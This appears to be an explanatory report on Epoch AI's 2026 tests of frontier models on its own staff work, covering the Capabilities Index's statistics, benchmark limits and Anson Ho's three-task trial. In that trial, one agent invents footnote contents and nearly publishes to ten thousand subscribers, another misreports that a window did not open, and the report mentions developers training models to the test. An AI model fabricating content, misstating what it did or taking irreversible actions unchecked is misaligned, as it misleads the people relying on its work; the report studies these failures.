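# Epoch AI's November 2026 test of frontier AI models on its own work

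## What Epoch tested and what it found

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the results of a test of six recent AI models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of an employee, and no model met that standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, so a choice of weak models can't explain the result.

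Both models were new. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra for this sort of use, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carries the headline "A new standard for professional work".

The "any task" finding does not cover making basic charts, a task Epoch had already dropped from the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because Epoch dropped a task that models could already do, the remaining tasks will tend to show models failing.

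### Who Epoch AI is, and who pays it

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gathers data on artificial intelligence and studies where it is heading. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. The volunteers turned the group into an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

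Much of what Epoch publishes is still data of that sort, in databases of AI chips, data centres, investment and the compute behind particular models. It also evaluates new models, builds benchmarks, polls people on how they use AI and forecasts the effects of AI on the economy. In one issue of its newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues reported that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States, and that biologists acknowledged using general language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The test draws its tasks from the work of planning the research behind such items, analysing the numbers and designing the graphics.

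Donors pay for most of it. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its grants on Epoch AI's *Funders* page add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other gifts listed are much smaller, such as $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in October 2026 and $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025.

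Epoch also sells research and evaluations, and its clients include companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and in 2026 it hired Epoch to audit the benchmark's data and work on a program that checks answers to a companion set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have hired Epoch for model evaluations, and Anthropic had it run a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. The method behind the ECI grew out of a collaboration with Google DeepMind researchers, according to Epoch's *Epoch impact report 2025*. Epoch also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and neither lobbies nor recommends policies.

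One of these arrangements, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, has caused trouble. OpenAI had paid for the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core, but many of the contributing mathematicians and the public did not clearly understand this when OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated the relationship clearly enough. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private so that it could still test models independently, but OpenAI's promise not to train on the rest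 was verbal. For the later and harder Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which OpenAI also commissioned, Epoch held back 20 of the 50 problems.

Epoch was author, employer and grader in the November test, and its interests could have biased the grading in either direction. It owns AI shares and has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have made it lenient, but it was also judging whether software could do its own staff's jobs, which might have made it strict. Probably more important, the grades reflect one employer's standards. Epoch likes clean, spare charts, and a different firm might have accepted a more crowded one.

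### Models, benchmarks and rubrics

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Models don't keep this status for long. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's October round, and both had successors by mid-November. Customers can use these models only through services that their makers control. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are published. Open-weight models can also be very capable. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each.

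Epoch's tasks require agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser and code, rather than replying just once to a message as a simple chatbot would. An agent asked to analyse a set of figures might open the spreadsheet, write a short program to process it, notice an error in one column, fix the program and then draft the text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA, a well-known example from late 2023, consists of science questions that experts wrote and then tried out on one another to make sure that, for example, a physicist would find the chemistry questions very hard. Each question has a correct answer, so a computer can mark a model's replies in moments. The score is the percentage of questions that the model gets right.

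A chart or a research plan has no answer key. For work like this Epoch uses a rubric, a list of criteria against which someone grades the piece. A rubric for a chart to accompany an article might, to take an invented example, have four criteria:

- The numbers match the source data.
- The axes have labels and units.
- The colours and fonts follow the house style.
- A reader can grasp the main point at a glance.

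The employee standard is a rubric score of 100%. Hong and colleagues treat anything less as a failed task, because a manager would reject such work from a person or ask for revisions. For example, a model's chart might have the right numbers, labels and style but so much detail that its point is hard to see. If the four criteria count equally, the chart would score 75%, and an editor would still send it back. Something close to this happened in October, when Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but produced a graph cluttered with too much information. One of Epoch's designers drew a clean, simple graph for the same task.

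### Why a high benchmark score may not carry over to work

AI models now beat people on more and more benchmarks, but their effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly. Hong and colleagues call this a "productivity paradox" and offer three reasons. Benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Their builders often calibrate them to show how much the newest models improve on older ones, without comparing them to human performance. And developers sometimes train a model towards the test.

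The need for easy grading limits the choice of tasks quite severely. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with the evaluation group METR, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent gets the documentation and a runnable copy of the program, but not the source code, and its version must reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. Tom Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks, but called this extremely speculative. He thought the precision of the task helped a good deal, because an agent can judge roughly how far it has got by comparing its output with the original's. Office work rarely provides such a reference. Someone planning a research project, for example, must first decide what a good plan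 would look like, and may find out only months later whether theirs was good.

Even problems in research mathematics must also have solutions that can be checked. For the collection of unsolved problems that accompanies FrontierMath, each contributor writes a program that can verify a solution. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said the hard part is thinking of suitable problems, because they must be unsolved and reasonably interesting and also happen to have checkable solutions. He admitted these constraints are somewhat unnatural.

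As a result, benchmarks lean towards narrow, self-contained tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports as typical, and adds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* reviews several benchmarks built from paid work and argues that their tasks are still well defined and depend little on anything outside the task. High scores on them would mean that people delegate more of the manual part of a job to AI, much as programmers already do with coding agents, but not that AI could do the whole job.

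In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho compares using benchmarks to predict automation to searching under a streetlight because the light is good there, not because the lost object is likely to be there. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, which took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to create. Ho thought that if any benchmark could give early warning of job automation, it was this one, but it soon ran into the same trouble as the rest.

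Setting the right difficulty is a separate problem. A question that every model answers correctly, or that none can, doesn't help rank them, so builders aim for tasks a little beyond the current best models. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning the top models all score near the maximum. Burnham estimated that GPQA lasted about two years, and Ho said that most benchmarks now last only months. Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before he released it.

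A scale built this way has no fixed relation to a job. A score of 20% may reflect questions that no professional ever meets, and a score of 95% may only mean that the builders underestimated the next generation of models. Epoch's employee standard is based on what the organisation would accept from a member of staff, and it doesn't change when a stronger model appears.

Training towards the test is the hardest of the three to measure from outside. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In the extreme form, called "benchmaxxing", a developer puts high scores first even while its model lags in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Epoch AI raises this as a possible worry about open-weight models in particular, since their developers have fewer resources and might spend them on a few central fields such as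 coding.

However, models have also improved on Epoch's puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and developers are unlikely to have trained models on that game. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in programming languages with little code to learn from as in common ones. So training to the test can hardly account for all of the progress, at least where answers are easy to check. It is much less clear whether this holds for tasks that need judgement.

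Burnham is more optimistic about benchmarks than this list of faults might suggest. When Ho said that a model with a high score on GPQA still cannot do all of PhD-level science, Burnham replied that the model's ability does generalize to other questions like those in GPQA. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the same model can plan a study or design a graphic that Epoch would publish. To find out, somebody has to give the model the task, let it gather the context itself, and check the results by hand.

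## The index that both leading models top

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. No single benchmark can compare models for long, because strong models eventually score near its maximum and models too weak for it all score near zero. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give this example in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to explain why they combined many benchmarks. Epoch built the index on their method. Google DeepMind paid for the paper, but Epoch holds full rights over the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

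### How many scores become one

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from education. It lets examiners compare students who sat different exams by estimating each exam's difficulty and each student's ability together. Epoch treats the models as students and the benchmarks as exams. Suppose models A and B both took a coding benchmark, while B and C both took a mathematics benchmark. B's two scores give some idea of how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, which lets Epoch compare A with C. One shared model makes a weak link, but the paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so there were many such links.

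Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model to a benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$, between 0 and 1.
- $C_m$ is the capability of the model. This is the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability.
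- $\alpha_b$ is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty.
- $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% for more capable models and falls towards 0% for less capable ones, which gives an S-shaped curve. A benchmark with a steep slope distinguishes well between models close to its difficulty but is nearly useless for the rest, while one with a shallow slope covers a wider range less precisely.

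Epoch's example uses two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, 4.6 × 0.08 is about 0.37, which gives 59%. The table adds Epoch's figures for two weaker models and, in the last two rows, the formula's results for the November 2026 ECI scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

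| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but from 169 to 174 the gain is only about half a percentage point, which noise can easily hide. Epoch therefore depends on harder benchmarks to rank the newest models.

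Epoch starts with the scores and works back to the capabilities. If a model scored 80% on both benchmarks, its ARC-AGI score would imply an ECI of about 152 and its WeirdML score about 163. The combined estimate would fall between the two. If the benchmarks were equally noisy, it would be closer to 152, because ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives a more precise estimate of capability. Epoch does this for all models and benchmarks at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores.

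The same model can score high on one benchmark and low on another because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, with an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, and 19% on FrontierMath.

### Where 130 and 150 come from

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so benchmark scores can't determine where zero lies or how big a unit is. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic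 model from 2024, has 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

A score of 174 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The scale has no maximum, and because both reference points are AI models, it has no mark for a competent person, let alone a competent Epoch employee. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

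It is less clear whether equal gains on the index mean equal progress. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. But when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Steady growth on Epoch's scale is then exponential growth on METR's. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes, and that neither really measures capability. This seems right about the shape of the trend, but stretching the axis doesn't change how the models rank.

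### Mathematics, software and the overall score

Ho and colleagues grant that no single number captures well what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest thing to try, and it works better than one might expect. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the ECI was 0.90, partly because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks. The lowest was 0.46, so the ECI is a poor predictor of scores on at least one benchmark it includes.

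On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. The researchers considered this weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images.

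Epoch also calculates scores for mathematics and software engineering, using only the benchmarks in each subject. These scores are on the same scale as the overall index. Epoch explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and an overall score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, and less well at other things. To get a subject score, a model must have results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject.

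The overall score can average out differences between fields, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 overall, then the highest score on the index and two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a model to write software would therefore have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

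The choice of benchmarks can reverse the overall order too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own composite, the Intelligence Index, and its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 in September. The two indices use different scales, so that five-point gap can't be compared directly with Epoch's two-point gap. But the firms disagreed about which model was ahead, which can happen without either making a mistake because their indices combine different tests.

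By November the two indices agreed on the top two models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra led in scientific research workflows, robotics (79 to 75) and building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable 5.2 led in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A near-tie in the composite index may just mean that such differences cancel out.

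### Why Astra went from 166 to 169

In the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart listed Astra at 169, up from 166. That tied it with Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 and put it ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, at 168. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166, tying it with Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A model's score can change like this even if nobody tests it again. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model affects the estimated difficulty of the benchmark it took, and therefore the scores of every other model that took it. The newest benchmarks are especially likely to cause revisions. At first hardly any model does well on them, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Epoch can learn little from them about how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated such difficulties.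 Epoch also adds benchmarks to the index, which had grown from the paper's 38 to 41 when Epoch wrote its overview. Epoch said in its newsletter of 8 July 2026 that seven more newly tracked benchmarks fed into it.

Scores can also shift because of the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which must stay exactly 20 points apart. If new data suggests that the underlying difference between them is smaller than Epoch had thought, the whole scale stretches. Shrinking that difference by 5%, with everything else unchanged, would raise a model at 166 by nearly two points and a model at 164 by almost as much. The scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 changed in a similar way, though new benchmark results could have produced the same change.

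Scores are comparable only when they come from the same date. Comparing Astra's original 166 with Fable 5.2's 174 gives a gap of eight points, but the gap on the November scale was five.

Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the change can't explain the October figures. The new method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and Astra stayed at 169.

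### The standings in November 2026, and how firm they are

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 when it came out, beating the previous high, Astra's 169. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the new score was above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted, but that it was one data point. GPT-6.2 Astra then came out and scored about the same as Fable 5.2, and on 17 November Hong described the two as the models at the top of the index. Epoch had announced no higher score by 3 December.

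Leads on the index have become short. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The November change of method mainly affected how Epoch handles uncertainty. The original method found the single set of capability and difficulty values that best fitted the scores. The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values and calculates how plausible each combination is, given the scores. Epoch publishes the average of a model's plausible capability values as its ECI, along with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Barry (2026) gives better-justified ranges and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

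Those comparisons are easier to use than the ranges. Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5, with which it had tied in October. If Astra still led Fable 5.1 by about three points, a 99% probability implies a standard error of a little over one point on the difference. A one-point lead would then mean odds of three or four to one that the higher-scoring model is more capable, and a five-point lead would make it close to certain. This is only a rough guide, since a model with few benchmark results will have a wider range. The two reference models have no range because Epoch fixes their scores by definition.

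However, the ranges depend on Epoch's assumptions, one of which has already drawn criticism. The probability distribution in Epoch's new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to how much depends on this choice. For example, with the slope and difficulty that Epoch gives for ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178. If Epoch had changed perfect scores to 99%, the same result would correspond to about 167.

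Epoch's treatment of noise gives such scores more weight, because it assumes that results vary most around 50% and less towards either end. A benchmark with a typical spread of ten percentage points in the middle would have a spread of about two at an expected score of 99%. Other benchmarks will pull the estimate back towards a sensible value, so an eleven-point swing in a published ECI is unlikely. Still, near-perfect scores are now common at the frontier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzles.

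To guard against this, Epoch puts benchmarks on a common scale and lists a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, though, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. As models improve, fewer benchmarks will produce scores within that range.

Some errors would not widen the range. Part of Epoch's data comes from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch tries to offset this by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. It has no similar remedy for developers who train towards the tests. If a company did this across many benchmarks, its model would get consistently high scores, which would produce a narrow range around a number that was too high.

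### What goes into the index

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to separate models. The collection has included mathematics problems (FrontierMath), science questions (GPQA), visual puzzles, image tasks and bug-fixing in real software. Epoch also keeps many old tests that are easy for current models, such as GSM8k (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge), to extend the index back to earlier models. In mid-2026 it began tracking more benchmarks of agentic work, forecasting and research-level physics, though not everything it tracks goes into the index. Most cybersecurity benchmarks go into a separate Cyber ECI.

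The only firm technical requirement is that a benchmark must produce a score between 0 and 1. This rules out contests such as WebDev Arena, where people choose which of two pieces of work they prefer and models receive chess-style ratings. Such comparisons are one of the more practical ways to measure the quality of a web page or graphic.

The formula could accept scores that a person assigned with a rubric, since those also run from 0% to 100%. The obstacle is mostly practical. Epoch needs results from many models of different strengths to estimate a benchmark's difficulty and slope well, and these are far cheaper to get when a computer does the marking. So the index, like the benchmarks, leans towards tasks with a checkable answer. Choosing an experiment that will settle a question has no such answer, and neither does deciding which of ten findings belongs in the first paragraph. Epoch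 could not have used the index to predict how the index's two leading models would compare on work of this kind, where they finished 17 points apart.

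## February 2026: a researcher tries to hand over three of his tasks

The test that separated the two models grew out of a much smaller trial, in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks. Epoch published his account on 6 February 2026.

Ho wanted to look beyond tasks that are easy to grade, because models had soon matched the human experts on GDPval with little visible effect on the economy. He suggested a less rigorous test, which is to let an AI attempt tasks that people regularly do at work, judge by eye whether the output is usable, and repeat the exercise to see how fast the models improve. He didn't present this as a new idea, since AI safety researchers already make similar judgements when they "red-team" a model (try to provoke dangerous behaviour and then rate the risk).

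Ho picked tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of which he had done himself. He wanted tasks that needed things AI was still bad at, such as long planning and taste, though he wasn't looking for the hardest parts of his job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. An agent passed if he would use its output in practice.

### Rebuilding the GATE website

GATE is Epoch's economic model of AI automation. It has more than forty parameters and a solver that improves its answer in many small steps. Some of its optional features make the simulation unstable. Visitors to the GATE website can set the parameters, see graphs of the resulting economic growth and read the documentation.

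Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a copy as good as the original. He gave it the academic paper, the live website, descriptions of the graphs he wanted and the permitted range of each parameter. He didn't give it the code, which Epoch had shared with only a handful of collaborators, so an AI model was unlikely to have seen it in training. Claude Code had a finished page to copy, which made its job easier than the one Epoch's web developers had faced, but the developers could go back and forth with the people who designed the model.

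Claude Code looked up the equations and quickly wrote a site that worked and looked good, but many of its numbers were wrong. Growth in gross world product, the total output of the world economy, was far below that in GATE's main scenario. It was 5–6% a year with little automation, fell to 3% with more, and returned to 5–6% near full automation. Ho remarked that most economists would probably find these lower rates more plausible than GATE's explosive growth, but that the dip should look odd even to them. The site also lacked some of the original's features, including a mode for comparing parameter settings.

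The wrong numbers made the site unusable, and they were the fault a casual visitor was least likely to notice. Ho caught them because he knew roughly what GATE predicts.

### Writing a newsletter article

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write its own version of an article Ho had already published about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the survey's questions, the outcomes and the results, and linked to several recent newsletter posts as examples of style. He told Claude not to look at any other posts, so that it wouldn't see the published version.

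The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the survey questions. It was a little stiff, and the description of who had answered the survey came near the end. It also contained unsupported explanations. For example, forecasters had greatly underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Claude attributed this, with no justification that Ho could see, to cybersecurity tests getting less public attention than coding or mathematics tests.

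Ho thought it a bit unfair to stop there, since his own drafts usually get plenty of comments. So he gave Claude two rounds of feedback, about forty comments of one or two sentences each. The next versions had graphs and links, but also new problems, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The writing was still stilted, with many inaccuracies and unexplained terms. The article was readable, but he felt he would do better to rewrite it from scratch.

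Forty comments is a lot of editing for an article whose subject and data Ho had provided. Ho thought that Claude's weaknesses in data analysis and graphing, and how little it knew about his preferences, in many ways held it back more than its prose did.

### Moving an article to Substack

The third task was the clerical job of moving a finished newsletter article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, the service that emails it to subscribers. For the website, Ho creates a new file in the site's code repository, copies in the text, formats the tables and attaches the images. Substack doesn't support tables, so he pastes in screenshots of them, and he adds the footnotes by hand. The whole job takes him about two hours.

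He first tried Claude with its extension for the Chrome browser. Claude clicked on the File menu to download the document, then reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see it open. Next it tried to select and copy the whole text. When that failed, it copied one block at a time, which was so slow that Ho restarted the task. On the second attempt Claude scrolled down the page and read the text from screenshots instead of copying anything, and Ho gave up on it.

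ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, did better. After one false start, it copied the main text into Substack. It then added only some of the footnotes, made up their contents, and put them in the wrong place as ordinary text. At one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers. The post wasn't published, and Ho stepped in.

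If near misses like that one mean Ho has to watch the screen for the whole job in case of a wrong click, he saves little of his two hours.

### How much weight the trial can bear

Ho was the only judge, and he had no rubric. He wanted an article that he would like, and he had already written one on the same material. Another editor might have accepted Claude's third draft, or rejected things that Ho let pass. *Gradient Updates*, the Epoch AI newsletter that published his account, also states on its home page that posts give their authors' views, not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole.

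The short time per task is probably a bigger limitation. Ho said he could have done much more to improve the results, and that some people get far more out of these tools than he does, such as Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, whose setup is much more elaborate. So the trial is decent evidence of what a busy researcher could get from AI in an hour, but weaker evidence of what the models could do at their best. It also doesn't show how the products compare, since Ho didn't run them all on the same tasks.

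### The forecasts, ten months on

Ho also forecast when an AI would succeed at each task on its first try. For the article, he allowed the same two rounds of comments.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

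For the GATE website, Ho started from METR's time horizon. The best AI models could then complete software tasks that take a person about six hours, with a 50% success rate. Ho expected two doublings during 2026, which he took to mean a horizon of about a day, and guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days to build the website. Two doublings of six hours make 24 hours of work, or three ordinary working days, so the trend put the task closer to within reach than "a day" suggests. He settled on only 10% because the GATE model's numerical problems would need a lot of trial and error, and because some bugs might show up only after many people had used the site in different ways.

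The publishing forecast is consistent with a similar calculation. METR's horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, which would cut a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. If that horizon doubled twice a year, it would reach Ho's two hours between early and late 2028.

He had no such trend for the article. AI writing had improved a great deal, and he expected rapid gains in coding to help with the analysis and graphs. But AI companies had more reason to work on coding than on writing. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Good writing is also hard to measure, so it is hard to train for. He found the reasons for slower progress stronger and gave the article the latest date of the three tasks, even though he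 finds writing one much easier than building the website. He thought this might be a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy.

No published rerun of the three tasks has settled these forecasts, and Epoch AI's list of his recent publications, *Anson Ho*, includes no follow-up. Failure on all three by the end of 2026 would be weak evidence about his judgement, because his own figures imply a 77% chance of that outcome if the three results are independent.

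Epoch's October test is the closest thing to a rerun of Ho's trial, and Hong and colleagues describe it as an expansion of that trial. It included interactive data tools and short research reports, which resemble Ho's first two tasks. Mantell and Stewart's verdict on the whole test was "not yet". But the models had one attempt and no human help, so a report that failed in October might have passed on Ho's terms, after two rounds of comments.

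Other evidence suggests that Ho may have been too slow, at least on the website. The program that agents rebuilt in MirrorCode might have taken an engineer several weeks, while Ho estimated only several days for the GATE website. In both cases, the agent can compare its copy with an original.

The best sign of progress on the publishing task comes from Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that an AI must play by clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. That is much faster progress than Ho's experience with Substack would have suggested. But losing a run does no harm, while an agent that publishes a garbled article may send it out in ten thousand emails that it can't take back.

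There is less evidence on writing. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes a similar trial, in which a journalist built an agent to take assignments from an editor and write the journalist's usual section of a newsletter. The journalist said it went "pretty well", but not well enough for anyone to lose their job. About six months later, the journalist gave Claude Fable 5 the bigger job of the newsletter's boss. Ho's date for the article still looks reasonable, and there is less reason to change it than the other two dates.

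### Why automating the tasks would not automate the job

The latest of Ho's 50% dates is early 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job then. The three tasks are only part of what he does, and if AI took them over he would probably spend the time on something else. The work AI still couldn't do would then limit how much got done.

His example is Epoch's podcast. The hosts have mostly prepared by thinking up questions. If Claude became better at this than they are, they would still have to understand the questions and, during the recording, ask good follow-ups that reflect what a listener would want to know. The bottleneck would shift from preparing questions to live conversation.

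Ho thinks the bottleneck can move surprisingly many times before nothing is left for the person to do. AI's abilities are so uneven that it is hard to guess what the next model will fail at, and people often don't notice a bottleneck until they run into it. People who reduce a job to one activity and forecast when AI will master it will therefore tend to predict automation too early.

Ho expected this process to delay the automation of his job, but not forever. He thought his working days would look much the same for a year or two, with more use of AI in the details. GPT-5.2 had already replaced Google as his usual search engine. Between 2027 and 2029, he expected AI to take over large parts of his present work while he managed several AIs, coped with their odd weaknesses and developed high-level ideas. After "a handful more years", he expected the job itself to disappear.

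The argument seems right about what one worker does next, but it doesn't show that an employer will need as many workers. If Epoch had five people writing articles and AI took over most of the writing, there might be enough new work for all five, or only for two.

The length of the delay depends on the rest of the job, which can't be judged from three tasks. Ho encouraged lawyers, economists, mathematicians and others to run the same trial on three tasks of their own. In June 2026 he and two co-authors attempted a more complete list of tasks for one occupation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. With such a list, a reader could see which parts of the job a new benchmark score covers. But even a complete list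 might not show how close the job is to full automation, because new tasks may appear and AI may not need to do all the old ones. For instance, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for each other, but AI systems might have other ways to communicate.

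## October 2026: Epoch turns its own work into a test

Ho had judged his three tasks by eye, which was good enough for a first look. To compare several models, and to repeat the comparison as new ones came out, Epoch needed fixed tasks and written criteria. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham built a continuing test with both, called the Epoch Automation Reports. Their first full report, *Can AI automate Epoch?*, came out on 8 October 2026, according to Hong's Epoch AI staff page. Hong had previously studied how models perform worse as their inputs get longer, which matters for office work because an agent often has to read a lot of material before it can start.

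### Eleven tasks in five areas

Hong and Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart list five areas:

- graphic design, such as the charts in Epoch's publications
- short research reports
- interactive data tools, which let visitors explore Epoch's figures on its website
- AI data centre research, a subject on which Epoch keeps a public database
- research design, which includes planning experiments

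The test has 11 tasks across five areas, an average of just over two per area, so each area's score depends on very few pieces of work. If an area has two tasks and a model improves from 40% to 90% on one of them, its score for that area rises by 25 points, but its overall score rises by less than five. The overall score is therefore much steadier than the area scores, though 11 tasks is still a small number.

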